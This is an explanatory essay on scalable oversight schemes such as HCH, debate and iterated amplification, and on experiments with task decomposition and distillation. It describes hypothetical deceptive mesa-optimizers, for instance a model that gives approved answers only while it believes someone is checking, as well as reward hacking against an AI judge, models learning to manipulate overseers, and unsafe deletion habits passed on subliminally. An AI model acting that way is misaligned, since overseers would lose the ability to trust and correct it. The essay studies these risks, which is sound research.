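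The savings multiply when subclaims split again. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, checking everything would take 99³ ≈ 970,000 judgements. If ρ is 4 at each level, Bob needs on the order of 4³ = 64 attempts to have a good chance of finding a flaw. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. For fragile arguments, the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano met therefore limits all black-box methods, and overcoming it would require some knowledge of how the judgements work.

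All these debates assume that the two sides are about equally able and that one has a reason to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions both assumptions and shows that a single untrusted AI can sometimes prove its answer to a much weaker checker. Its main method requires the answer to stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that nothing similar can work for every computation that consults human judgement, because the checker has to check every judgement if the result depends on all of them.

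*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence that debate helps in practice. Researchers trained language models on mathematics problems using rewards from an AI judge. A model trained alone learned to win the judge's approval without solving the problems, and debate training reduced this. The experiment tested whether the models' answers were correct, which is easier to measure than whether the models had hidden aims.

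For HCH, the most important claim is that no part of the tree is working against the user. Taken literally, this claim is false if even one node among a billion is bad. Someone who knows where that node is can point to it, but if nobody knows, random checks would have to cover most of the tree to find it.

A weaker goal could instead be to ensure that a few bad nodes can't change the tree's answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works only if the people make different mistakes, and copies of Hugh may make the same ones.

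## What does training the tree into a single model add?

Making the tree robust against a few bad nodes helps only if the nodes are separate. But any practical version of HCH depends on distillation, the training step that turns the work of many separate calls into one learned system. If that system has an aim of its own, there is no majority of honest nodes to outvote it.

### One layer at a time

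Each pass through Christiano and colleagues' training loop picks a question from a broad collection, has the human (or H′, the model that imitates the human) answer it with help from the current model X, and trains X to give that answer directly. The collection must include subquestions as well as the questions users care about. If Hugh needs to know how many people ride the number 7 bus before he can judge a transit plan, X must be trained on questions like that one.

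The loop never runs the whole tree. Each training example comes from a single layer: one human (or H′) and a handful of calls to X. With ten subquestions per person, that means one Hugh and ten calls to a neural network, instead of a tree of 1.1 billion Hughs. The other Hughs only define what X should answer. The defences inside the tree therefore have much less to apply to. An inspector can read the ten subquestions and the ten replies, but X reasons inside the network, where there are no notes to read or messages to shorten.

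### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five kinds of puzzle. One was the repeated shuffle. In the other four, X had to evaluate a variable defined by a chain of assignments, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the label of a group of connected points, or find the distance between two points on a map with 64 points and 128 one-way links. OpenAI said it used a program in place of the human because a real person would introduce complications, and that it planned to use one later.

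Most of these puzzles split into smaller ones, but X learns the map puzzle by gradual improvement. To find the distance from x to y, the program asks X for the first stop on the way, asks how far that stop is from y, and adds one. At first X can only guess the stop, so the program takes one suggestion from X and a second either from X or at random from the neighbours of x. It asks X which of the two is closer to y and returns that one, and X trains on the result. After enough repetitions, X learns to find good routes.

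This is a small search with X as the judge, so errors in X's distance estimates can affect which stops it learns to suggest. Here the program could look up whether two points were neighbours, which gave the estimates a reliable starting point, but there is no such lookup for questions about good transit policy.

The researchers compared the loop with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trains on the correct answers. The loop solved the puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. As outside help, supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop used only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the puzzle.

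So a model can start from random guessing and learn to answer hard questions without anyone giving it the answers to them. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. The experiments also measured only accuracy, so they provide very little evidence about whether a far more capable X would acquire aims of its own.

### Same answers, different reasons

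Christiano and colleagues consider it an advantage that the trained model X doesn't have to follow the tree's method, because X may find a shortcut that considers the whole problem at once. But this also means that training checks only X's answers, not how X computes them.

A model with two adjustable weights, a and b, shows the gap. Suppose its answer to the one training question is a + b, and the right answer is 1. The settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all score perfectly. If its answer to another question is a alone, the three settings give 1, 0 and 0.5. A real network has billions of weights, so a huge number of settings fit the training data. Training tends to find some more readily than others, but nobody can reliably predict which.

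Suppose X has matched the tree on a million transit questions. It may have learned to predict what a careful Hugh would say. Or it may have the aim of keeping the transit authority reliant on it, and give Hugh's answers because it judges that to be the best way to do so. In the second case X is a mesa-optimizer, like the ones a search inside the tree could produce, even though no Hugh had that aim and no message contained it. The two versions of X would give different answers only when another answer served the aim better, for example once X believed that nobody was still checking.

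Hubinger calls this a problem of inner alignment, meaning whether the trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on. Outer alignment is the separate question of whether HCH itself is safe, so proving that HCH is safe would leave inner alignment unresolved. The inner alignment problem would disappear if X matched HCH on every possible question, because X's motives could then never change an answer. Hubinger notes that this would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

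Newer proposals have the same problem. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025), Mai, Kaczér and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a very capable model splits up a task, a human-level AI solves and judges the pieces, and the capable model puts them back together. In their example, an agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. A bad plan books tables at every restaurant that anyone likes before looking for one they all like, even though each piece of the plan works properly. Mai and colleagues hope that a model trained on well-behaved pieces will also learn to combine them well, but they say their scheme doesn't directly address inner alignment.

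One partial remedy is to train on the reasoning as well as the answers. Researchers already train single models on the work of groups of models, because groups are slow and expensive to run. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model debate problems, usually in groups of five, and trained other models on the debates. The trained models did 4.8 per cent better than an ordinary single model and only slightly worse than the group. In a pilot study, models trained only on final answers had tended to fit the training task and generalise poorly. The most dependable method rewarded individual steps of reasoning. It raised the models' score for checking their own intermediate steps, as rated by another language model, from 2.41 to 4.07.

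Written steps narrow the gap by giving an overseer more to check, but they don't close it, because a model can learn to write the steps that earn rewards while reaching its answer some other way. Luo and colleagues also kept only debates that led to an answer they knew to be right, but amplification is meant for questions where nobody knows the right answer.

### Inspecting the model while it learns

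Hubinger describes two ways to look for a bad aim during training. One is intermittent oversight, in which a human inspects X every time the developers update the system that X is learning to imitate. The human gets help from copies of an earlier version of X and from tools that show what happens inside the network. With this help, the human is always at least as strong an overseer as anything X has trained to imitate.

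X could still overtake the overseer. If it compresses the tree's work into a more efficient procedure, it may become more capable than its targets. Hubinger thinks the method needs this compression to compete with other ways of building AI. Hiding a bad aim may also be easier than finding one, even when X and the overseer are equally capable.

How useful inspection is depends heavily on how often training produces a bad model. Suppose the check passes every good model and catches nine bad models in ten, and the developers train a new model after each failure. If one trained model in ten is bad, only about 1 per cent of the models that pass are bad. If nine in ten are bad, about 47 per cent of those that pass are bad.

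Relaxed adversarial training, Hubinger's other method, makes the inspection part of the training. X is trained both to match the tree and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that X will do something catastrophic. This could steer X away from deception before it starts, whereas an occasional check may come after X has learned to hide it. The risk is that X learns only to look harmless to the overseer, since that is what the training directly rewards.

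It might be easier to verify a simpler property that rules out deception, and Hubinger suggests myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the consequences. A model that isn't myopic might give Hugh bland replies because they make his final answer easier to predict, which would improve the model's score in the next round. Myopia would remove that motive from X, but it wouldn't remove the agency of the tree X imitates, so a perfectly myopic copy of HCH would still answer "42" whenever Hugh would.

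### Learn from people, or search for a new way to think?

Developers could avoid imitation altogether by rewarding correct results, for example in physics, and letting training search for any reasoning that produces them. Two alignment researchers who debated this choice agreed that each approach has its own kind of danger.

A search for new ways to reason may find one that is alien and hard to understand, because nobody showed the system how to think. Imitation avoids some of this, but a system that learns from people and has to satisfy human overseers absorbs a lot about people. The more pessimistic researcher thought this would make the system harder to oversee. If a physics system doesn't need to model people, overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as a warning. If modeling Hugh is useful for its task, they have to distinguish attempts to help him from attempts to manipulate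 him. The pessimist saw no hope of telling these apart reliably, even after 20 years of work.

The optimist replied that the task matters more than the training method. A system that sells things must understand customers however it learned to reason, while amplification could produce a physics system that knows little about people. But the optimist accepted that feedback on a system's reasoning as well as its results gives it more information about people. As an illustration, the optimist guessed that a physics system would get ten times as much of this information, but a marketing system only 1 per cent more.

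The optimist still thought amplification was over a hundred times more likely to work as a plan, because learning from people how to reason is much easier than rediscovering it from scratch. A system's ignorance of people would also give less protection as the system became more capable, since it could learn about them quickly once it had a reason to. Hubinger adds that an AI limited to science and engineering couldn't help align later systems, because its safety would depend on never thinking about people.

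Distilled HCH could combine the two dangers. X trains on Hugh's answers, so it has to know a lot about him, but training searches for any internal process that reproduces those answers, whether or not it resembles his thinking. X could therefore have a detailed knowledge of people and an alien way of using it.

### Twenty rounds of copying

Each round of distillation copies the previous system imperfectly, and the next round builds on the copy. If every round preserved 99 per cent of what makes Hugh trustworthy and nothing corrected the loss, twenty rounds would leave

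0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82 per cent. Trustworthiness isn't really a quantity of this kind, because the missing 18 per cent could be a lot of harmless slips or one dangerous habit. The assumption that losses simply multiply can also fail in either direction.

Losses can grow faster when an answer depends on several others. In the shuffle puzzle, finding the result of 2k shuffles takes two correct answers about k shuffles, and there are five levels of difficulty from two shuffles to 63. If training adds an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each level, X gets 99 per cent of the answers right at the first level and 0.99³ ≈ 97 per cent at the second. By the fifth, it gets 0.99³¹ ≈ 73 per cent right, compared with 95 per cent after five rounds of simple copying.

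Christiano and colleagues saw a much smaller decline, with accuracy only slightly lower at each level than at the one before. X kept practising the easy questions, so early errors could shrink even after later answers had begun to depend on them. The splitting program also returned a question mark when X's replies contradicted each other, which kept some errors from being taken as answers. A real Hugh could also correct mistakes that he recognised.

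An early critic of amplification was more worried about errors that Hugh would like. The critic had no real objection to distillation itself, and thought experiments would largely settle whether it works. The critic saw the danger in how people would use the models between rounds. Suppose Hugh asks several copies of X for a transit plan and stops as soon as one gives him a plan he likes. The next X trains on the plans he accepted, so it learns to quickly produce plans he will accept. After a few more rounds, X may be very good at getting Hugh to accept things, and he would be relying on copies of X to notice this. If he starts looking for corrupt models, he will favour the ones that look least corrupt.

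If Hugh picks one plan out of ten in each of twenty rounds, the selection could total 66 bits, compared with 40 bits in the search through a trillion timetables. The total would be lower if each new model kept only part of what the previous selection had favoured.

In the critic's other example, Hugh means well but doesn't trust the later Hughs, who will have more powerful assistants. He asks his own assistants how to phrase reports so that the later Hughs make the right decision. X then learns from his example to manipulate people.

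The critic admitted that both problems would be easy to patch, but argued that fixing holes until you can't think of any more is a poor basis for trust. The hope in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* is that the whole system stays aligned if training keeps every learned part aligned. The critic doubted that "preserving alignment" from one round to the next is even a well-defined goal. A spam filter is safe while all it can do is sort mail, but each new X gets harder tasks and more ways to act than the last, so good behavior on the old tasks is weak evidence of good behavior on the new ones.

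### Copying fades, but preferences build up

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when models are trained on their predecessors' output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave a model a trait, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and had it answer questions. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and repeated the process. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, one model's mystical tone lasted for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. When the models wrote documents instead of answers, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

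By contrast, traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, when the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's and started that training from the predecessor. The answers stayed fairly coherent. Starting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth.

These loops included no human and didn't split up questions, so they cover only part of amplification. But they support the critic's view that the selection matters more than the copying. They also suggest that training X to imitate Hugh is safer in this respect than training it to win his approval, which Hubinger already distrusted. Fading could also be harmful, because if training added corrigibility to the original model, it may fade like any other trait.

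Repeated training may also add less ability than it seems. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, a 2026 paper on models that learn from their own verified solutions, performance rose over the rounds of training, but the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts at each problem. The training had mainly made it easier for the model to reach solutions it could already find. HCH is supposed to escape this limit because Hugh's way of splitting up questions adds something new in every round.

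### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also inherit a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained a small language model to favour a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them. The second model then became more likely to name that animal.

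*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) proposes an explanation based on shared weights, which the model with two weights illustrates. The model's answer about numbers is a + b, and a now also represents its fondness for owls. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training the teacher to like owls moves it to (1, 0), which also changes its number answer to 1. The student trains only on that number. Because both weights affect the number equally, the usual training method raises them equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The student now gives the same number as the teacher and has half of the teacher's fondness for owls.

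Earlier results by Cloud and colleagues suggested that the effect might require teacher and student to start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues found that it doesn't, though a shared origin makes it much stronger. Among students that ended up favouring the animal more than any comparable student whose teacher had no such preference, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same original model. The increase was 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order.

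The signal can be very crude. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a sequence. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits similar to the teacher's.

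A student model can inherit a way of acting from its teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) started with a teacher that was too ready to delete things. They trained students only on records of the teacher doing safe tasks, after removing every record that mentioned deletion. On ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for a model without this training. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

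In all these experiments the researchers planted the trait in the teacher, so the experiments show how an aim could carry over from one model to the next, but not how X would first acquire one. They still weaken any defence that relies on reading what passes between the parts of the system, because a reader can find nothing wrong with a list of numbers. An overseer may do better by examining the student itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the changes training made to the student's weights, without needing the training data.

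In the ideal loop, Hugh writes every final answer himself, which would probably destroy most hidden signals of this kind. In practice, H′ writes most of the answers that X trains on, and Hubinger also allows X to sometimes stand in for the human. The text then comes from models, and hidden traits pass on most strongly if those models share an origin with the next X. Restarting from the same original model in every round prevented traits from growing in the experiments by Roe and colleagues, but it preserves that shared origin. Starting from a differently trained model would probably weaken the transfer, but the results of Tang and colleagues suggest some of it could remain.

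## What have experiments with task decomposition shown?

Experiments on copying show what training might add to a tree, but a tree is worth copying only if it can do the work. HCH relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can split any task until each piece takes one person a few minutes. The closest thing to a test is to give people or language models small parts of a problem, without showing them the rest, and see what they produce together.

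Experiments with task decomposition can test whether a tree is capable, whether it keeps errors from spreading, or whether it develops anything like an aim. Most of the evidence is about capability, some is about errors, and very little is about aims.

### Ten minutes each

Ought first tested task decomposition on people. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles that needed both mathematics and code. Each had ten minutes on a puzzle before passing a shared document and the unfinished code to someone who had seen neither. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) reports that the programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

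The longest chain had 41 players. A mistake in one line of its code went unfixed to the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, so reading them took the whole turn. Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

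This is weaker evidence against factored cognition than it looks. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so those chains got less time than one person would have needed for the harder puzzles. The players also had little chance to learn how to divide the work. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient working in chains than alone.

The game was also a chain, so a player couldn't send out several subquestions at once. Ought (2018) describes other software, Mosaic, for trees of people. Mosaic limited each person's time and the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace. When a subquestion could obviously be split up well, someone with unlimited time and full background knowledge answered it directly, which left the other participants the subquestions that might not split well.

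Ought later switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. In one trial, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge rated one step without seeing the other steps, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

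Ought (2020) collected 2,722 ratings for 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the largest trees, which had about four steps on average, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the pass mark and the rule for combining ratings after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy fell from 69 per cent to 59.

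The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which is consistent with the claim. The rest of the review implied that they were immature adults, but this evidence was scattered over about 5,000 characters, so no short quote could convey it. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one setting. In eight, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

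A false claim could pass in these trees without anyone misbehaving, because a judge could reason sensibly from the text in front of him and still be wrong about the review. Inspecting a tree one step at a time could likewise miss a hidden aim, because the evidence of it may not appear in any single step.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI had more success using a language model on a task that splits easily. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Three levels of splitting were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

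People trained the model by writing summaries for single nodes and by choosing between the model's attempts. They could work from the summaries one level down, so they didn't have to read the book. Having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. After training on only the first branch of the trees, the model could already summarize the rest.

About 5 per cent of the finished summaries matched the quality of human ones. The summaries often left out important details or missed the wider context. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir, a woman called Laura has aggressive breast cancer, with no explanation of who she is. That detail had passed from one passage up to the root of the tree without the context that gave it meaning.

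The program did all the splitting, so the experiment tested only how well a model combines answers. Information also moved more freely than in weak HCH, because each node saw earlier summaries from its own level. The reward scheme is the feature most relevant to agency, because Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately and passed no reward between nodes. Training therefore gave the model no direct incentive to write summaries that would steer the nodes above, as it would have if the model had been rewarded for the final result.

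### Answering in separate rooms

Reading the messages in a tree is useful only if those messages produce the answer. A language model's written reasoning may have no effect on its answer, or may leave out something that did. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting questions into subquestions reduces these problems.

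One of the 1,200 questions might be whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In chain of thought, the ordinary method, the model reasons step by step in a single text. In factored decomposition, one call to the model could count the members of LostAlone and another the members of Guster, and neither call would include the original question. The model then answers that question from the two replies.

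Factored decomposition was right 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.0 per cent for chain of thought, but its answers depended much more on the written reasoning. When the researchers inserted mistakes into that reasoning, the final answer changed in 33.6 per cent of cases, compared with 9.6 per cent for chain of thought. Factored decomposition also reduced the effect of misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. These cues lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for chain of thought.

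The protection against the cues came from keeping the calls separate. When the model wrote and answered its subquestions in one continuous text, the cues lowered its score by 16.0 points, more than they did with ordinary chain of thought. This supports HCH's rule that each copy sees only his own question. But the rule can't remove biases that every copy already has, including Hugh's own values.

The higher figure for inserted mistakes also has a drawback. If an answer really depends on the subanswers, an inspector learns more by reading them, but an error in one is more likely to reach the user. A tree that is easier to inspect may therefore need more checking.

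Ought also took up this approach. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) argued that visible intermediate steps make a system safer and easier to interpret, but that such systems may need better tools to compete with models whose reasoning is hidden.

### Models that call themselves

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a system very close to weak HCH. The model can pause its work by writing a question between two special markers. A fresh copy starts with only that question and can ask further questions in the same way. When the copy finishes, the system adds its answer to the paused text and discards everything else the copy wrote. If the calls never produce an answer at the root, the system's output is undefined, as it is when every Hugh forwards his question unchanged. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines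 how models learn to work this way, predicting each word from the currently active text alone.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a looser version for inputs too long for a model to read. The text is stored in a programming environment, and the root model is given little more than the text's length and opening words. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can call another model on each part, thousands of times if necessary. This setup resembles Ought's pointers.

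One test had 20 questions about pairs of entries in a long list, so the work grew with the square of the list's length. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. It was then made the root of a recursive system that kept the text outside the model and could call the smaller GPT-5-mini. This system scored 43.9 with no calls allowed, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with three. On a search through 1,000 documents, which were too long for GPT-5 to read directly, the system scored 88.0 without any calls and 91.3 with one level. Most of the gain on that search therefore came from keeping the text outside the model, and little came from the tree of calls.

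Adding levels could also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 66.0 on questions about large collections of computer code when it made no calls, but only 44.0 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weaker results at greater depth to mistakes in the code it writes. When the models lower down also have to write code, they make the same mistakes, and their calls fail too. More levels help a reasoner that delegates competently but can hurt one that doesn't, so we can't predict a deep tree's performance from its size alone.

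### A million steps without a mistake

Small error rates become serious when every step has to be right. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that a thousand steps in a row all succeed is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. For a million steps, it is effectively zero.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) nevertheless had a small language model complete a task of that length. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini chose each move, given only the rules, the last move and the current position of the disks.

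At each step, the system collected answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If a call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 35 per cent. A lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

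The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent and equally likely, but this was not true at a few steps. At one of them, some calls mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, and the vote took 18 rounds. The right answer won because it was still the most common. If the mistake had been more common, a stricter vote would only have made the wrong move more certain. A vote among copies of Hugh would fail in the same way if a bad argument persuaded most of them.

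The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or unusually long, to reduce shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about one time in ten, while shorter ones were wrong roughly one time in a thousand. Once a model's reasoning had gone wrong, it tended to repeat itself, which made the answer longer.

Like the game with the programmers, this was a chain in which each worker took over an unfinished job from the one before. It went far better because a few lines could describe the whole state of the puzzle and the next step was always clear. The researchers had included a winning strategy in every prompt, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. They were testing whether models can carry out a plan, and left open whether models can find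 one.

The chain resembles an agent in that it worked toward one result for a million steps, although no call lasted longer than a single move. But it would probably fail the behaviour test, because it follows a procedure without adjusting it to reach the goal. If someone rearranged the disks at random halfway through, calls that kept following the rule would almost certainly never reach the finish, since only about one legal arrangement in 3,300 lies on the strategy's route there.

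Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting work into very small jobs could make AI safer, because developers can confine and audit a call that receives very little information, and separate calls are less able to collude. They didn't test this. The suggestion is plausible for a puzzle with a known solution, but for a task like transit planning it has to be weighed against the evidence that narrow jobs can also hide harm from the model doing them.

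### Do most hard problems split?

The alignment researcher who expected HCH to inherit the selection effects of human institutions also doubted that it could do much. In a deliberately one-sided essay written before these experiments, the researcher argued that people are bad at splitting up hard problems, and that this is clear to anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees. The researcher dismissed some earlier successes because the experimenters had chosen tasks that were easy to split and had split them themselves. The same objection applies to the book summaries and the million-step puzzle.

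One of the essay's examples is a contract written by a business owner who knows what it should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law. Even if both mean well, the researcher would expect their contract to be worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries but still have no general solution. The difficulty is passing knowledge from one person to another, which HCH requires at every call.

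An engineer who shared these doubts described working on devices that combined lasers, chips and software. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change the algorithm, but nobody would discover this if one person saw only the laser and another saw only the software. Teams of ten coped by constantly explaining things to each other. The engineer thought that replacing them with a hundred people, each working a tenth of the time, would wreck the project.

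Nobody in this debate denies that some problems split well, as manufacturing does on an assembly line. But HCH has to split almost every subproblem it reaches, and a single one that it can't split may block the whole task. This is a strong argument against expecting HCH to match every other system, though a weaker one against using a tree for tasks that people already know how to divide.

Defenders of factored cognition pointed out several differences between a tree of copies and a company. For example, once developers work out a good way for copies to cooperate, every copy has it, while a company has to train each new employee. The researcher accepted this point but replied that the proposals should then make it much more central, and that people should test it.

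The size of the tree was more contentious. If each node asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ calls, which might use strategies that no human organisation could. The researcher answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by saying it might behave differently at enormous scale.

One defender predicted the poor results of the ten-minute game before anyone played it. The defender guessed that players would need over 50 times as long as one person working alone to solve one hard puzzle, or about 1,500 turns. The longest chain anyone played had 41 turns. If the guess was about right, the game was far too short to show whether a much larger group would succeed, and small experiments with people can't easily settle the argument, whichever side is right.

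### A good split has to be found

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The weaker claim is that a good decomposition exists for every question. We can state it by saying that a list of simpler statements explains a statement s if s must be true whenever all of them are:

(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) implies s.

Each simpler statement can have its own explanation, and the tree is complete when a human judge can verify every statement at the bottom. In debate, it may be enough that such a tree exists for the correct answer, because a capable debater can supply it. In HCH, each Hugh has to find a good way to split his question himself, often before he understands the problem.

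An essay series that set out this distinction expressed cautious optimism about debate but doubt that HCH would become superintelligent, because people find better concepts and ways to divide a problem as they learn about it, while most copies of Hugh start from the beginning. A reviewer of the series replied that a tree of a billion people wouldn't have to reason like one person and could use brute force to try a great many ways of dividing a problem. That might work, but such a massive search tends to favor answers that exploit any weakness in the tree's judges.

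Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence about whether a model can find useful ways to divide a problem. They tested GPT-5.2 on hard problems built from linked subproblems. It solved 38.7 per cent alone, 50.6 per cent with code and one level of recursive calls, and 65.6 per cent when the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems. In mathematics, the recursive system scored only 5.6 per cent without the hints, compared with 26.0 for the plain model, but 32.0 with them. Useful ways to divide the problems existed, but the system mostly failed to find them without hints.

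Models can find ways to split up tasks in easier cases. In a pilot experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, some model calls proposed ways to break up a long multiplication and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit problem right and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This is a real tree that chooses its own subquestions, but the hypothesis was least in doubt for long multiplication.

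### Ten thousand agents

The largest teams of AI agents have solved much harder problems than multiplication. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This is strong evidence that many AI agents can solve a problem that human experts had failed to solve, but much weaker evidence for HCH, because large agent teams usually work differently from HCH.

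Agents in these systems usually share state. An agent can read and change files that others have written and return to its own notes, so a plan can last as long as the project does. Even the recursive systems of Zhang and colleagues keep their variables from one step to the next. Weak HCH has no such state, and Ought's version of strong HCH uses fixed snapshots instead. Bad habits can also spread through shared work, as Vaid found with cheating.

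Agents also use tools to gather evidence themselves, for example by running a program, searching the literature or submitting a proof to a checker. Ought considered giving the people in a tree access to the outside world, but saw that their actions would interfere with one another. It suggested controlling access with a pointer that only one node can hold at a time and that expires after a single message. Restrictions like this would considerably slow down a team of 10,000.

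Developers also commonly train such models by rewarding correct results, so the agents don't imitate a person anyone already trusted. This may not matter much in mathematics, because a valid proof is valid whatever the agents were trying to do. One participant in the argument about splitting problems had been far more hopeful about mathematics than about real-world problems. A transit plan has no proof checker, so its users would have to trust the process that produced it.

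### The experiment that is missing

All these studies measured whether the answers were right, what they cost, how far errors spread, or how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. None looked for an aim that the tree had but none of its members shared, so their success is not evidence that such aims don't arise. Zhang and colleagues say that how to build guardrails for recursive systems is highly underexplored.

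Researchers could apply the behaviour test by giving a tree a long planning task, changing a circumstance partway through, and checking whether its answers shifted together to protect some result that nobody had asked for. They would also have to give the task to the same model working alone, because a preference that every copy already has could otherwise be mistaken for an aim of the tree. It would also help to vary the tree's depth and to compare calls that start fresh with calls that keep a memory of earlier exchanges, since, according to the arguments about HCH, aims should be more persistent when conversations last.

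Recursive language models would suit this experiment because every call passes through software that can record it. But the trees Zhang and colleagues tested had at most three levels of calls. Even if researchers found no new aims at that depth, we would still know little about a tree with ten levels and a billion calls.

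## Do the same worries apply to systems built from different AI services?

HCH and the recursive language models repeatedly call one kind of reasoner. Engineers more often combine components that do different jobs. For example, a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could become extremely capable this way without ever becoming a single agent. If he is right, some of the dangers of HCH may come from building the whole system from copies of one person.

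### Many services and no general agent

Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job with limited time and resources. A superhuman translator would count, even though good translation takes wide knowledge of the world. So would a service that builds new services. If the transit authority needs a forecasting tool that doesn't exist yet, that service can train one or assemble it from existing parts. Together, the services can therefore take on any task, as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could, although no single service can. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that people who talk about AGI usually mean an agent. In his view, agents are one kind of product the technology can supply.

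Drexler thinks there is an extraordinarily weak case for assuming, as people in AI safety often had, that a set of rational agents would behave like one larger agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one, and in game theory, rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. Services can also compete or criticise each other's proposals. A client who distrusts one service can ask its rival, an option we miss if we treat the two as one agent. A service that works as a fixed function, always giving the same output for the same input, can't bargain with other services or adjust its behaviour to suit them.

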